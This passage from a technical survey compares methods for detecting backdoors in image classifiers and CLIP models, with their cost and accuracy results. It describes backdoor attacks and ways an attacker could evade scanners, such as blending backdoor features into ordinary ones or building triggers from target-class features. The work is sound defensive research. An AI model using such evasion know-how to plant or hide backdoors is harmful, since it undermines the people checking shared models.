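The 50 classes always included the true target, even for ImageNet, but a defender who doesn't know the target would have to scan every class. At the same speed, CLIP-Inspector would take up to 20 hours to scan 1,000 classes, compared with five days for Neural Cleanse and almost seven for the method by Tao's team. CLIP-Inspector is faster by a constant factor, so its scan time still grows with the number of classes.

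The search also can't be much shorter without recovering less effective triggers. With larger batches and only 16 steps, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 95% to 89%, and on one dataset of human actions it fell from 84% to 19%. With 100 images instead of 1,000, the average fell to 60%.

### Avoiding the loop

Some methods identify the target label before reconstructing the trigger. *InverTune* (2025), which repairs CLIP-type models, first searches for the target among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using text descriptions of them. If the attacker's target is not one of these classes, the method relies on a similar class being included. BTI-DBF, a method for ordinary classifiers, reconstructs a trigger without identifying the target label.

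*Isolate Trigger* (2025) splits the work between a fast check called Steps, which doesn't loop over the classes, and a slower method called DMS, which examines only the samples Steps flags. Processing one sample with Steps took 0.27 seconds on traffic signs and 0.53 seconds on the 65-class PubFig model, compared with 75 and 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse. DMS took 22 seconds on traffic signs and 541 on PubFig, where it was slower than Neural Cleanse. The time saved therefore depends on how many samples Steps flags.

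K-Arm's pre-screening can also detect backdoors on its own, without any trigger search. Shen and colleagues applied it to eight models with input-dependent triggers, four for CIFAR-10 and four for traffic signs. With a slightly stricter setting, it found all eight backdoors and raised no false alarms on eight clean models.

Yu and colleagues go further and read only the weights of the network's last layer. This layer multiplies the image's internal features $f(x)$ by a set of weights $w_t$ for each class $t$ and adds a constant, the bias. When the attacker trains on a triggered image $\hat{x}$, the gradient of the loss for the target class's weights is

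$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=(p_t-1)\,f(\hat{x})$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model currently gives to the target. Since $p_t$ is below 1, each training step adds a multiple of the triggered image's features to $w_t$. This can leave the target class with unusually large weights, but in one of their backdoored models the bias grew instead, and in others only the shape of the weight distribution changed. Their scanner, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures of abnormality and compares the result with a profile of clean models.

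A scan takes about one millisecond on an ordinary processor, whatever the number of classes. Yu and colleagues, who developed the scanner, report a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95% on more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 types of trigger. The scanner identifies a suspected target label but doesn't recover a trigger, so a defender has none to inspect or use to repair the model. An attacker who controls the training could also try to keep the last layer's weights looking normal.

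A model-sharing site could still use a fast check of this kind to choose which models to search fully. If it scanned 10,000 clean models at that false positive rate, it would flag about 95 of them. Checking those with Neural Cleanse at 61 hours each, the time for a 1,000-class ImageNet model, would take one graphics card about eight months. With K-Arm and pre-screening, at 224 seconds each, it would take six hours.

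## Can a trigger that is not a fixed patch be recovered?

A faster search doesn't help if it can't represent the trigger. Most of the methods so far look for one mask and one pattern that work on all images, which suits a white square or a sticker. An attacker can also use a slight warp, a photo filter, or a network that draws a new trigger for every image. ABS could invert simple filters with a single layer of weights. Later methods let a whole neural network change the image. Such a network could also turn a picture of a frog into a picture of an airplane, so these methods need a rule that ties the search to the backdoor.

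### Why one mask and one pattern are not enough

Stamping a patch replaces a pixel's value $x$ with $(1-m)x+m\Delta$. The new value depends only on the old value of the same pixel, and $m$ and $\Delta$ are the same for every image.

WaNet, a warping attack, shifts the content of every image by small amounts, so each pixel takes its value from a nearby position. Suppose two photographs both have the value 100 at some pixel, but the nearby position has 100 in one photograph and 200 in the other. After the warp, the pixel is 100 in the first and 200 in the second. A mask and a pattern can't produce both results, because they always turn equal values at the same pixel into equal new values.

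Photo filters often raise contrast. For example, a filter that doubles each pixel value's distance from 128 turns 100 into 72 and 150 into 172, so a difference of 50 between two images becomes 100. A mask multiplies that difference by $1-m$, which is never more than 1, so it can add a tint or fade the picture but can't raise the contrast.

Some attacks compute a separate trigger for each image. The input-aware dynamic attack trains a generator network to do this and penalises it for giving two images the same trigger. ISSBA (invisible sample-specific backdoor attack) uses a network to hide a short string of text representing the target label in each image as faint noise. A mask and a pattern could reproduce any one of these triggered images, but Neural Cleanse needs a single mask and pattern that work on all of them.

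### How badly the standard search does

Neural Cleanse might still find another small pattern that activates these backdoors. *UNICORN* (Zhenting Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. The study used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with a yellow 3×3 patch, an Instagram filter called 1977, or WaNet. For each trigger, it tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean models with four scanners that search for a mask and a pattern. The table shows how many models each scanner flagged.

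| Scanner | Patch | Photo filter | WaNet | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| K-Arm | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TABOR | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Hu and colleagues | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Neural Cleanse's accuracy was 95% for patches, 67.5% for WaNet and 52.5% for the filter. Calling every model clean would have given 50%. Although Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse also fails on some deep networks with an ordinary patch, the choice of network doesn't explain the low accuracy on WaNet and the filter, because accuracy on the same network was 95% with patches.

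The recovered patterns were weak too. The pattern Neural Cleanse recovered for the patch worked on 92% of test images, but those for three photo filters worked on 64% to 74%, and the one for WaNet on 62%. The weakest, at 56%, was for BppAttack, which uses a reduced number of colour levels as its trigger.

The closest evidence on how Neural Cleanse handles triggers that differ by image comes from tests of related scanners. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* tested three of them on 20 models with the input-aware attack. K-Arm, which also represents the trigger as a mask and a pattern, found 2 of them, ABS found 3, and DeepInspect, which trains a generator, found 4.

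### FeatureRE: agreement inside the network

That work also introduced FeatureRE, which looks for regularity in the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels. A warp changes different pixels in every image, but the network learns to react to all warped images in the same way. Wang and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of CIFAR-10 models backdoored with six attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack. Most triggered images produced similar values in the 3% of neurons that mattered most for the backdoor, and clean images did not.

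Let $A$ be the part of the network up to the last convolutional layer and $B$ the rest, so that $A(x)$ is the list of internal features for an image $x$. A mask $m$ now selects features instead of pixels, and $t$ holds the values that the trigger gives them. FeatureRE assumes that the features of triggered images lie in the set

$$H=\{a : m\odot a=m\odot t\}$$

If the layer has 500 features and the mask selects 25, every triggered image has the same values for those 25, and the other 475 can be anything. Wang's team calls $H$, the set of such feature vectors, a hyperplane. Strictly, a hyperplane fixes only one value, so $H$ is the intersection of 25 hyperplanes.

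The defender could look for $m$ and $t$ directly, much as Neural Cleanse does in pixel space. But pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, while internal features have no such limits, and a search could settle on a combination that no image produces. FeatureRE therefore also learns a transformation $F$ of the image. It represents $F$ by a U-Net, a network that takes an image and returns one of the same size, and solves

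$$\min_{F,\,m}\;\ell\Big(B\big((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot t\big),\,y_t\Big),\qquad t=\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; m\odot A(F(x))$$

The values in $t$ are averages over transformed images, so real changes to the input have to bring them about.

Three constraints apply:

- The transformed image stays close to the original, with an average squared difference of at most 0.15 after the usual rescaling of pixel values.
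- The selected features have a standard deviation of at most 0.25 across transformed images, so that these images agree on them.
- The mask selects at most 5% of the features.

For each pair of source and target class, the search then runs as follows:

1. Transform a batch of source images with $F$ and average the selected features to obtain $t$.
2. Put $t$ into the features of the untransformed images, compute the loss towards the target label, and update $F$. Add a penalty if the images changed too much or the features disagree.
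3. Compute the loss again and update the mask, with a penalty if it is too large.
4. Repeat for up to 400 epochs. Flag the pair if inserting $t$ sends more than 80% of the images to the target label.

Wang's team uses K-Arm's schedule to avoid running every pair in full. The search needs about ten clean images per class, and accuracy fell sharply with fewer.

The next table gives detection accuracy on 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for each trigger. The filter here is Nashville, one of the two filters that ABS was built and tested on.

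| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 83% | 60% | 50% | 93% |
| WaNet | 78% | 73% | 73% | 93% |
| Input-aware | 58% | 55% | 55% | 95% |

FeatureRE's lead is largest on the input-aware attack, where it found 19 of 20 backdoors. It also reached 90% on WaNet models for handwritten digits and for traffic signs. The evidence on ISSBA is thin because Wang's team tested only five backdoored and five clean models, trained on a 200-class part of ImageNet. FeatureRE found four of the five backdoors without a false alarm, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 34%.

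The recovered mask can also be used to repair the model. Reversing the sign of the features it selects cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% across five groups of models with filter, warp and input-aware triggers, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the model so that the backdoor features don't work independently of the others. When Wang's team tried this, FeatureRE's accuracy dropped from 98% to 65%, but the model's accuracy on clean images also fell from 94.3% to 87.4%, and the trigger's success rate fell from almost 100% to 93.7%. The team argues that a backdoor without this independence must mix with ordinary features and so damage the model. One attack on one dataset supports this, but a more careful attacker might evade FeatureRE with less damage.

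### UNICORN: searching for the right space as well

UNICORN keeps the mask and the pattern but applies them somewhere other than the pixels. Faint vertical stripes, for example, change every pixel of an image. A Fourier transform describes the image as a sum of waves, and there the stripes change only the few numbers that belong to one wave. In that description, the stripes are a small patch. UNICORN writes every triggered image as

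$$\tilde{x}=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

where $\phi$ translates an image into another space and $\phi^{-1}$ translates it back. If $\phi$ leaves the image as it is, this is the formula for an ordinary patch. The defender doesn't know which space the attacker used, so UNICORN learns the translation together with the mask and the pattern, using one U-Net, $P$, for $\phi$ and another, $Q$, for $\phi^{-1}$.

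This definition includes every trigger, but it also includes every other change to an image. Suppose $\phi$ appends a single extra number, 0, to the image. Let $\phi^{-1}$ return the image unchanged when that number is 0 and paint an airplane over it when the number is 1. A mask that covers only the extra number can then turn any picture into an airplane, and it is as small as a mask can be. Only the other conditions can therefore distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary change. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that an unconstrained search finds general transformations with no particular connection to the backdoor.

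Their main safeguard is again the independence of backdoor features. UNICORN uses a second mask, $m'$, for up to 10% of the features in the last convolutional layer. It takes those features from a triggered image and all the others from a different clean image, $x'$, and requires the network still to predict the target label:

$$L_{\text{dis}}=\ell\Big(B\big(m'\odot A(\tilde{x})+(1-m')\odot A(x')\big),\,y_t\Big)+|m'|$$

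A ResNet18 with a planted patch gave the target label 95% of the time when the other features were replaced with those of random clean images.

The full objective is

$$\ell(f(\tilde{x}),y_t)+w_1\lVert Q(P(x))-x\rVert+w_2|m|-w_3\,\text{SSIM}(\tilde{x},x)+w_4L_{\text{dis}}$$

The first term pushes the model to predict the target label. The others keep $Q$ close to the inverse of $P$, the mask below 10% of the learned space, and the triggered image similar to the original. Each limit's weight is positive while the search violates that limit and drops to 0 once the search meets it. UNICORN repeats the search for every label and flags the model if any recovered trigger works on more than 90% of unseen images.

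On the models from the table of mask-and-pattern scanners above, UNICORN detected 19 of 20 patch backdoors, 20 of 20 filter backdoors and 18 of 20 WaNet backdoors. It also flagged one of 20 clean models. Each scanner's number of false alarms is the same for all three triggers, so the team probably used a single set of 20 clean models. One false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%.

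In a larger test of eight attacks and nine network designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using ten clean images per class for the search, the recovered triggers succeeded on 95.60% of unseen images on average. Success rates for patches, filters, warps and reduced colour levels were all between 93% and 97%. Without $L_{\text{dis}}$, the average on one network fell from 94% to 65%. Dropping a condition should make it easier to fit the images used in the search, so the search presumably found changes that suited those images better than unseen ones.

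The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* presents UNICORN as robust because it handles many kinds of attack, but the eight attacks it was tested on don't include the input-aware attack or ISSBA. In all eight, the attacker applies the same operation to every image, even when the changed pixels differ. A U-Net could in principle produce a different change for each image, but UNICORN's results don't show whether the search would find the right change.

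### BTI-DBF and BAN: finding the ordinary features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN search for backdoor features without prior information about what they look like, and must repeat the search for each possible target. BTI-DBF first uses clean images to identify the features that ordinary classification needs, then looks for the backdoor among the rest.

*BAN* (2024) analyses this method in detail. Writing $y$ for an image's correct label, the first step of BTI-DBF looks for a mask over the internal features:

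$$\min_m\;\ell\big(B(m\odot A(x)),\,y\big)-\ell\big(B((1-m)\odot A(x)),\,y\big)$$

The network should classify clean images well from the features inside the mask and badly from the features outside it. The second step trains a generator $G$ that alters images slightly. It should leave the features inside the mask alone and disturb the others as much as possible:

$$\min_G\;\big\lVert m\odot\big(A(G(x))-A(x)\big)\big\rVert-\big\lVert(1-m)\odot\big(A(G(x))-A(x)\big)\big\rVert$$

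Neither formula contains a target label, so BTI-DBF doesn't need to loop over the classes. If the model has a backdoor, disturbing the leftover features should activate it, and the defender can then see which label the altered images receive.

*BAN* points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask. Adding features to the mask usually lowers the first loss, so the mask tends to fill up with ones. If a backdoor feature is inactive on clean images, its value is 0 whether or not the mask includes it, so leaving it out would not lower either loss.

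In the second step, a full mask leaves no features outside it, so the second term is always 0 and the best generator returns every image unchanged. The defender would then find no trigger in a backdoored model. The corrected version, BTI-DBF*, takes its first step from BAN, which penalizes larger masks. Features that don't help classify clean images therefore end up outside the mask, where the generator can change them.

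BAN's own detector also uses adversarial neuron noise, which consists of small changes to the network's weights chosen to increase the loss on clean images as much as possible. In a backdoored model, exciting the backdoor neurons is an easy way to cause mistakes, so the noise tends to activate the backdoor even though the defender has no trigger. The mask then separates ordinary features from backdoor features while the backdoor features are active, which addresses the problem of silent features. Like FeatureRE and UNICORN, the detector still relies on ordinary and backdoor behavior using different features, so an attacker who mixes them could make it less reliable too.

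### What a freer search costs

A search with more freedom finds more in every model. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of changes that a search can express, and $L_t(\mathcal{F})$ the lowest loss that any of them reaches for label $t$. Then

$$\mathcal{F}\subset\mathcal{F}'\quad\Rightarrow\quad L_t(\mathcal{F}')\le L_t(\mathcal{F})$$

for every label of every model, clean or backdoored. Going from patches to arbitrary transformations makes the target label of a warped backdoor easier to reach, but it does the same for the labels of a clean model. The step is large. For a traffic-sign image, a mask and a pattern have 4,096 adjustable values, while a U-Net typically has millions of weights.

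FeatureRE's own tests show the effect. The team varied its three limits on 20 clean models and 20 with the input-aware attack:

| Limit | Setting | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the image | 0.05 | 18 | 0 |
| | 0.15 (default) | 19 | 1 |
| | 0.35 | 20 | 3 |
| Spread of the features | 0.10 | 17 | 1 |
| | 0.25 (default) | 19 | 1 |
| | 0.50 | 19 | 2 |
| Share of features selected | 3% | 17 | 0 |
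| | 5% (default) | 19 | 1 |
| | 10% | 19 | 2 |

Wang's team concludes that FeatureRE is insensitive to these settings because accuracy never fell below 90%. That is true for a collection in which half of the models have a backdoor. Where backdoors are rare, the false alarms in the last column matter much more. Flagging 3 of every 20 clean models means about 150 false alarms per 1,000. With the tightest limit on the change to the image, the test had no false alarms but missed two backdoors.

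These counts would probably be worse if FeatureRE relied on its limits alone. It also uses a check developed by Liu and others to distinguish planted backdoors from naturally occurring patterns, so the 5% false alarm rate is for the limits and the check together.

A defender also can't choose the limits by looking at the suspect model. In UNICORN, the mask may cover at most 10% of the learned space. UNICORN compared the internal features produced by the recovered and planted triggers, using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. For a patch, the similarity was 0.46 with a limit of 1%, 0.88 with 10% and 0.80 with 20%. The search couldn't express the trigger under the 1% limit, and it drifted towards something else under the 20% limit. The 10% limit was also best for the filter, the warp and the reduced colour levels, which is encouraging, but finding it required knowing the planted triggers.

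### MM-BD: giving up on the trigger

MM-BD (2024) avoids the problem by not reconstructing anything. It measures how far a class can get ahead of all the others. For each class $c$, it computes the maximum margin

$$M_c=\max_{x}\Big[Z_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}Z_k(x)\Big]$$

where $Z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ and $x$ can be any picture with valid pixel values. The search starts from random images and follows the gradient. It needs no clean images, and nothing requires the result to resemble a photograph.

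MM-BD relies on poisoning having a similar effect on the target class whatever the trigger looks like. The poisoned training images show many kinds of objects and have only the trigger in common, so the network learns to give the target class a very high logit and suppress the other classes whenever it detects the trigger. An image filled with the features the network associates with the trigger can therefore give the target class a larger margin over the other classes than any ordinary class can reach. MM-BD fits a distribution to all the classes' margins except the largest, and flags the model if the largest is too large to come from that distribution.

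Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and searches for the smallest change that achieves it, whereas MM-BD puts no limit on the change and searches for the highest confidence the network can reach. MM-BD therefore makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape and has no transformation to constrain. It detects a warp the same way it detects a white square, provided each produces an unusually large margin.

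MM-BD identifies a suspected target class but, like DFBScanner, recovers no trigger. It compares classes with one another, so, like the anomaly index, it needs some classes that aren't targets. The mark a backdoor leaves may also be faint, which could explain why MM-BD missed the less reliable backdoors in Ma and colleagues' tests.

### When the search names the wrong class in CLIP

CLIP has an open list of possible labels, so InverTune first picks a target class and only then reconstructs a trigger. To pick the class, *InverTune* looks for one change that disrupts the classification of all images. It compares the predictions before and after, and chooses the class whose share grew most:

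$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

InverTune first changes images without aiming for any particular class. It relies on the backdoor being the easiest way to disturb the model, so that many of the misclassified images get the attacker's label. It then searches for a mask and a pattern that produce that label, while keeping the triggered image similar to the original, both visually and in CLIP's internal representation.

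In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that the class InverTune picks as the target depends on the shape of the trigger. They first tested it on a CLIP model backdoored with BadCLIP, an attack that optimises a small patch, with "banana" as the target. InverTune correctly identified "banana", which received 76% of the predictions after the disruptive change. They then built the same backdoor with a trigger that covers the whole image. The new trigger worked on 94% of images, but InverTune picked "screen", which received 73% of the predictions.

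InverTune's repair failed because it chose the wrong class. After InverTune treated the model for "screen", the trigger still worked 72.62% of the time. When the team gave InverTune the correct class and changed nothing else, the trigger worked 3.45% of the time, with the same accuracy on clean images. So InverTune's mask and pattern were good enough to remove even a trigger that covers the whole image.

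InverTune made the same kind of error on a second attack, BadVision, which hides a faint optimised pattern across the whole image. The target was "mushroom", but InverTune named "maraca", and "mushroom" came seventh among the predictions. After the repair, the trigger still worked 55.70% of the time. InverTune left success rates below 10% on the five other attacks tested with the same CLIP model.

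Wang and Cai's team describes the disruptive change in InverTune as a localised patch, while the 2025 description of InverTune calls it a universal perturbation. The result therefore applies to a patch-based search. A version that uses a faint change to the whole image might identify the right class for BadVision, but it might also fail on patch triggers. The team ran both kinds of change on 256 photographs, trying only to move CLIP's representation of each image as far as possible from the original. The table shows how much the probability of the true target rose, and where the target ranked among 1,000 classes by that rise.

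| Backdoor | Change to the whole image | Patch in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision (whole image) | +30.61 points, rank 1 | +0.03 points, rank 218 |
| BadCLIP (corner patch) | +0.11 points, rank 147 | +3.43 points, rank 1 |

The search patch was 32×32 pixels in the centre, while BadCLIP's trigger is 16×16 pixels in the bottom right corner. The search patch therefore didn't need the right position or size, but it did need to be a patch. One remedy is to run both searches, which takes roughly twice the computation. Another is to search class by class, as CLIP-Inspector does, so that no early guess can exclude the true target, but then the computation grows with the number of classes again.

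GARD, the team's own defence, applies both kinds of change to images but does not identify a class or reconstruct a trigger. It retrains the model to give the altered images the same internal representation as the originals. The trigger's success rate fell below 1% for all six attacks on both CLIP models tested. It also fell below 1% for attacks designed to resist GARD.

That result depends on a fairly large and very clean set of images. With 20,000 labelled photographs, GARD reduced BadVision's success rate to 0.63%, but with 1,000 the rate was still 87.59%. Adding one poisoned image to the 20,000 raised BadCLIP's success rate after the repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. The defender also never learns whether the model had a backdoor.

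## Why do clean models sometimes look backdoored?

In some of the clean CIFAR-10 models that ABS scanned, the best recovered pattern sent up to 80% of the test images to one label. Several of these patterns looked like deer antlers. The search had found a feature of the class, as Neural Cleanse did when it recovered a wing for "airplane". A stricter statistical threshold removes most of the false alarms that come from testing many labels, but it doesn't remove these natural triggers, because images really are easy to push to that label.

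A natural trigger can be very small. In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues found one of 25×25 pixels, about 1.2% of a 224×224 photograph, that made a public ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos, a kind of small songbird. The trigger looks something like a junco's eyes and beak.

### How a class feature becomes a small trigger

A network adds up evidence for each class and picks the highest total, so it can answer "deer" without a whole deer in the image. Suppose a frog photograph gives "frog" a logit of 9 and "deer" a logit of 1, and real antlers usually add 4 to "deer". Pasting ordinary antlers onto the frog raises "deer" only to 5. But the search can choose any shapes and colours, so it can find a pattern that activates the antler features far more than a real antler does. If that pattern adds 10, "deer" reaches 11 and the network answers "deer". A pattern that adds roughly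 the same amount on every background makes the network answer "deer" for most images.

When two classes look alike, a small change can be enough to make a clean model mistake one for the other. In one clean model from the second TrojAI round, two classes of synthetic road sign are both blue octagons that differ only in a small symbol in the middle. ABS recovered a trigger that resembles the second sign's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse wrongly reported the model as backdoored. Size alone could not distinguish such symbols from the round's planted polygon triggers, which covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. Liu and his co-authors estimate that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

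A universal adversarial perturbation produces the same result without resembling any object. In a linear classifier, a change $\delta$ to the image shifts the lead of one class over another by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, where $w_i$ is the difference between the two classes' weights for colour value $i$. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest possible shift is

$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

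A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. Changing each value by $\epsilon = 8/255$ is hard to see, but with an average $|w_i|$ of 0.1, the changes add up to a shift of about 9.6 logits. A linear model uses the same weights for every image, so the same pattern works best on all of them. Deep networks are not linear, and the best change varies from image to image, but the images have enough in common for one pattern to fool the network on most of them.

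Accidental universal patterns can also hide a real backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) observe in *Pick your Poison* that the trigger search for the target label often settles on one of these patterns instead of the planted trigger, so Neural Cleanse misses the attack.

### How common natural triggers are

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural triggers in 56 published models that other people had trained on clean data. Forty were image classifiers, half for ImageNet and half for CIFAR-10, and the rest processed text or program code. For each kind of planted trigger in the literature, the team looked for a natural trigger of the same form and accepted it only if it was no larger than the planted one. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

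The next table gives the attack success rates of natural triggers that work on all classes, using the CIFAR-10 test set. The team tried five or six random target labels, and the table shows the best result for each model.

| Form of trigger | Average over 20 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.86% | 100% |
| Faint noise that hides a text string | 95.53% | 73.45% | 99.60% |
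| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89% | 95.54% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% | 61.34% | 99.91% |
| Photo filter | 67.99% | 29.51% | 94.41% |
| Input-aware | 57.73% | 37.46% | 82.08% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.50% | 18.90% | 46.38% |

The first row shows why a limit on the trigger matters. A classifier should answer "airplane" when an airplane covers half of the picture, and few people would call that a flaw. The patch row is more worrying, and the effect also appears on larger images. A natural patch covering 0.9% of the image made an ImageNet model give the same label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation photographs. The planted patch in a comparable backdoored model covered 4.6%.

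Warps, in the last row, are an exception. The team concludes that they have no natural counterpart, because ordinary photographs don't contain such small twists of lines. A warp that works on nearly every image is therefore stronger evidence of tampering than a patch that does the same.

Tao and colleagues trace most natural triggers to the training data. Using 100 images, they built triggers that fooled three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs at once, then tested them on five other networks. Most worked more than 70% of the time. One type, which changes the whole image's style, worked on only about half of the images for some of the networks. They suspect that networks trained on the same pictures pick up the same accidental regularities. Changing the network design or the training procedure had less effect.

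Older scanners found far fewer of the 315. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and the search that replaces the mask with increases and decreases found 65. Finding fewer helps a buyer who worries only about tampering, because each natural trigger a scanner finds may become a false alarm.

### Comparing a pattern with the difference between two classes

K-Arm's symmetry check uses trigger sizes to recognise natural triggers, while EX-RAY examines the network's internal features. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), who introduced EX-RAY in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, argue that a planted trigger causes the wrong answer through features that don't belong to the target class. For example, a purple polygon isn't a feature of any road sign, whereas antlers are a feature of deer. EX-RAY therefore takes a pattern recovered by another scanner and tests whether it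 acts through the features that already distinguish the original class from the target class.

To find those features, the method exchanges them. If two people's faces differ only in the nose, swapping the noses swaps the names that a face classifier gives them, and swapping the mouths as well is unnecessary. EX-RAY does this with the outputs of an inner layer. Let $A$ be the network up to that layer and $B$ the rest, let $x_v$ be an image of the victim class $v$ and $x_t$ an image of the target class $t$. The method looks for the smallest mask $M$, with values from 0 to 1, for which

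$$B\big(M\odot A(x_v)+(1-M)\odot A(x_t)\big)=v$$
$$B\big((1-M)\odot A(x_v)+M\odot A(x_t)\big)=t$$

In the first line, the target image receives the selected features of the victim image, and the network's prediction changes to $v$. The second line describes the reverse exchange. A mask of all ones always satisfies both conditions because it swaps every feature, so the search starts there and shrinks the mask. The search minimizes the sum of the mask values plus a cross-entropy term for each condition. Each cross-entropy term has a large weight while its condition fails and a small weight once it holds.

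The full check has these steps:

1. Run a scanner such as ABS to obtain a pattern that sends images of class $v$ to class $t$.
2. Compute the mask $M_1$ that separates clean images of $v$ from clean images of $t$.
3. Compute the mask $M_2$ that separates images of $v$ from the same images with the pattern added.
4. Treat the pattern as natural if the two masks overlap enough, as defined by

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})\;>\;\beta\cdot\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\;\sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

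Suppose a layer has five features and the mask between the two classes is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A natural pattern might give the mask (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.8), which overlaps the class mask by 1.8, the full size of the smaller mask. A planted trigger might give (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.3), which overlaps it by 0.3 out of 1.8, or 17%. With $\beta$ at one half, EX-RAY would classify the first pattern as natural and the second as planted.

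The optimisation is partly random, and the defender may have only a few images, so two masks can differ even though they do the same job. EX-RAY therefore also tries each mask in the other's place. If the swaps still change the model's predictions for more than 80% of the images, EX-RAY classifies the pattern as natural. The model passes if all its recovered patterns are natural.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a pattern can also send an image to $t$ by hiding the features of $v$. A one-sided mask from $v$ to $t$ would record only the features that $t$ adds, so such a pattern would look like a backdoor trigger. In the test on polygon triggers from the second TrojAI round, EX-RAY flagged 198 of the 276 backdoored models and 19 clean ones. The one-sided version flagged the same number of clean models but only 157 backdoored ones.

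The table compares ABS alone with ABS followed by EX-RAY on TrojAI and ImageNet models.

| Models | Backdoored models found: ABS | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged: ABS | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, photo filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, photo filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
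| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, photo filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed at least 78% of the false alarms in every row, but it also removed up to 30% of the true detections. ABS flagged so many clean models partly because the team allowed large triggers, up to 1,600 pixels in round 3, so that ABS would miss few backdoors. The organisers had used adversarial training in that round to push the classes apart, but ABS still flagged 41% of the clean models in the polygon scan. Round 4 supplied only two to five clean images per class, which made accidental patterns easier to find.

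The team chose the size limits using the same models, so the table's results may be slightly inflated. But the AUC also rose on the competition's hidden test sets, from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. The check took an average of 95 seconds per model, on top of 337 seconds for ABS.

Because EX-RAY doesn't rely on trigger size, the trigger search that runs before it can allow very large patterns. This helps with the composite attack, whose trigger is a second object or person in the picture. For each of five datasets, Liu and colleagues trained 20 models with this backdoor and compared them with 20 clean ones. ABS alone classified 58% to 70% of the models correctly. ABS with EX-RAY, allowing triggers of half the image, classified 83% to 88% correctly.

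An attacker can exploit the central assumption by building the trigger from features of the target class. Liu's team cut pieces from a dog photograph, used them as triggers for "dog" in CIFAR-10 models, and trained ten models for each trigger size.

| Trigger size in pixels | Success on clean models | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 10 of 10 |
| 120 | 56% | 10 of 10 |
| 160 | 63% | 8 of 10 |
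| 200 | 70% | 5 of 10 |

The team argues that the largest trigger is hardly an attack, because covering a fifth of the image with a dog fools most clean models. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also shows that the distinction between natural and planted triggers becomes less clear when a trigger is made of target-class features.

### Removing the target class before the search

A natural trigger depends on what the network has learned about the target class, so a defender can make the network forget that class and then search. Zhao, Li and Chen (2024), in *UMA*, call this unlearning-based model ablation. For each class $t$ they make a copy of the model and retrain it to minimise

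$$\sum_{x\in X_t}\big|Z'_t(x)-\bar z_t\big|+\sum_{x\notin X_t}\ell\big(f'(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_{x\notin X_t}\big\lVert Z'(x)-Z(x)\big\rVert$$

$Z$ and $Z'$ are the logits before and after retraining, $f'$ is the retrained classifier, $X_t$ is the set of clean images of class $t$, and $\bar z_t$ is the average logit that the original model gives $t$ on images of other classes. The first term lowers the logit for $t$ on images of $t$ to $\bar z_t$, so that a deer gets about the same deer logit as a frog does. It doesn't push the logit lower because that could also erase a backdoor. The other two terms preserve the model's behaviour on the remaining classes, with $\beta$ set to one divided by the number of classes. Zhao and her co-authors also freeze the first 40% to 50% of the layers, because these detect edges and textures that triggered and clean images share.

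The search then looks for a mask and a pattern that make the altered copy classify images from the other classes as $t$. If the original model was clean, a small pattern has little left to exploit, so the pattern has to be large or work badly. If the model has a backdoor, the trigger should still work. As in Neural Cleanse, the search adjusts the weight on the mask size, here to keep the pattern's success rate between 60% and 90%.

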